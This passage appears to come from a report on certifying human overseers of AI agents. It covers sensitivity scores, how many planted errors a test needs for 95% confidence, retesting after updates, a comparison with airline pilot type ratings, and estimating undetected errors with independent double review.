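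d′ is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after each has been converted into its distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 90% becomes 1.28, 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. The three overseers below each review 20 planted errors and 80 correct items.

| Overseer | Errors rejected | Correct items rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2.56 |
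| D | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 1.28 |
| E | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 0 |

All three have the same hit rate. E rejects nine tenths of whatever she sees and can't tell good work from bad. An employer who recorded only her responses to the planted errors would rate her as highly as C.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act's focus on automation bias may lead providers to design systems that encourage overseers to reject the system's outputs too often, which costs the deployer money and may violate the rights of people whose applications were sound.

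The share of planted errors also matters. In this test one item in five is wrong, so 69% of C's rejections are right. At work the agent might err on one item in 50. In 1,000 items C would then catch 18 of the 20 errors but also reject 98 correct items, so only 16% of her rejections would be right. She may well respond by becoming more lenient. If she rejects only 1% of correct items, with the same sensitivity, she will catch about 59% of errors instead of 90%.

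### How many planted errors are enough

An overseer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has caught 90% of them, but 20 is a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 68% to 99%, so she may miss almost no such errors or nearly a third of them. If her true rate were 68%, she would still have about a one in forty chance of catching 18 or more.

To show with 95% confidence that an overseer misses fewer than 5% of errors, an employer would need her to catch 59 planted errors out of 59. Someone who misses exactly 5% has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching *n* in a row, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. To show that she misses fewer than 1%, the employer would need her to catch 299 out of 299.

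A test that allows no misses can fail a good overseer because of a single miss. The table shows alternatives that give the same 95% confidence.

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance that someone who misses 2% will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |

An overseer who misses only 2% easily meets the standard but would fail the shortest test seven times in ten. If her employer lets her retake it until she passes, a pass no longer gives 95% confidence, because a poor overseer would eventually pass by luck too.

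The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. Fifty-nine versions of the same wrong total are closer to one error than to 59. An employer who wanted the same assurance for each of ten kinds of error would need 590 errors, 59 of each kind.

If one item in five is a planted error and each item takes five minutes, the 59-error test takes about 25 hours. Planting errors at the realistic rate of one in 50 would better show how the overseer behaves at work, but it would take nearly 3,000 items, or about twelve weeks at 50 a day. That is feasible if the items are part of her normal workload. It may still be too much for a firm with one overseer, which might have to accept a weaker claim. For instance, catching 29 out of 29 errors shows that she misses fewer than 10%.

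### Repeating the test

A pass shows only that the overseer understood the agent as it was on the day of the test. She may forget rare failures, as drivers in Beggiato's study did, so the employer should test her again after perhaps three months, without another lesson beforehand. Each test should use new tasks, since she may remember the answers to old ones.

Each update is another reason to repeat the test. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because a change in the system's logic can make overseers' earlier training obsolete. The provider could reduce the work by picking out the tasks on which only the old or only the new version succeeds. In the earlier example of Marvin's update A, that would be 30 objects in 100.

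The provider is also best placed to supply recorded tasks with an answer key, since it sees errors from many customers. The deployer would add cases from its own work and run the test. Splitting the work this way would help with a mismatch Laux and Ruschemeier identify in the Act, which makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias although the bias appears in the deployer's workplace.

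The results from the two halves of the test are best read separately. If an overseer forecasts failures well but misses them in her work, she probably needs more time, practice or authority. If she catches errors but forecasts badly, she may be catching them by checking everything, and the employer should find out what happens when she can't check everything.

### Comparison with a pilot's type rating

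Aviation already has a system of this kind. An airline pilot needs a type rating, a licence entry for one type of aircraft, and must pass a practical test to get it, normally in a simulator. In Europe, the pilot usually has to pass another check each year to keep the rating, and airlines generally run further simulator checks in between. The examiner can simulate an engine failure during take-off without endangering anyone, and judge what the pilot does.

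The checks don't guarantee an accurate mental model. Most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had presumably passed theirs, yet few could describe how to abandon a take-off at low speed. A check finds only the misunderstandings that somebody thought to test for. But once investigators had identified the problem with hold mode, the NTSB could ask for a simulator demonstration of it, which would be useful to every 777 pilot until the logic changed.

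An agent built on a language model has no list of failures comparable to the one for an aircraft type, and its failures may change with the next update. Two companies may also give the same agent different tools and instructions, so an error common at one company may never occur at the other. An overseer therefore can't be rated on an agent in quite the way a pilot is rated on an aircraft type.

Even a perfect score on a test with planted errors is evidence only about errors like the planted ones. Suppose an overseer catches all 59 planted errors, and errors of that kind make up 70% of the agent's real mistakes. If she misses 4% of that kind and 60% of the rest, she misses about 21% overall, and her test result would not show it.

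The employer can get a rough idea of what the test leaves out by having two people review the same finished work independently. Say one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with six in common. The first reviewer caught six of the second's ten, or 60%, so her 12 errors are probably about 60% of the total, which would be about 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about four remain undetected. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The EDPS already recommends independent double checks for high-stakes decisions, with a record of how often the reviewers disagree, so some organisations will have most of the data.

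The estimate is too low when the same errors are hard for everyone. Only one of 12 programmers fixed the code that merged back-to-back classes. Two reviewers with the same difficulty would usually both miss the error, so neither count would include it.
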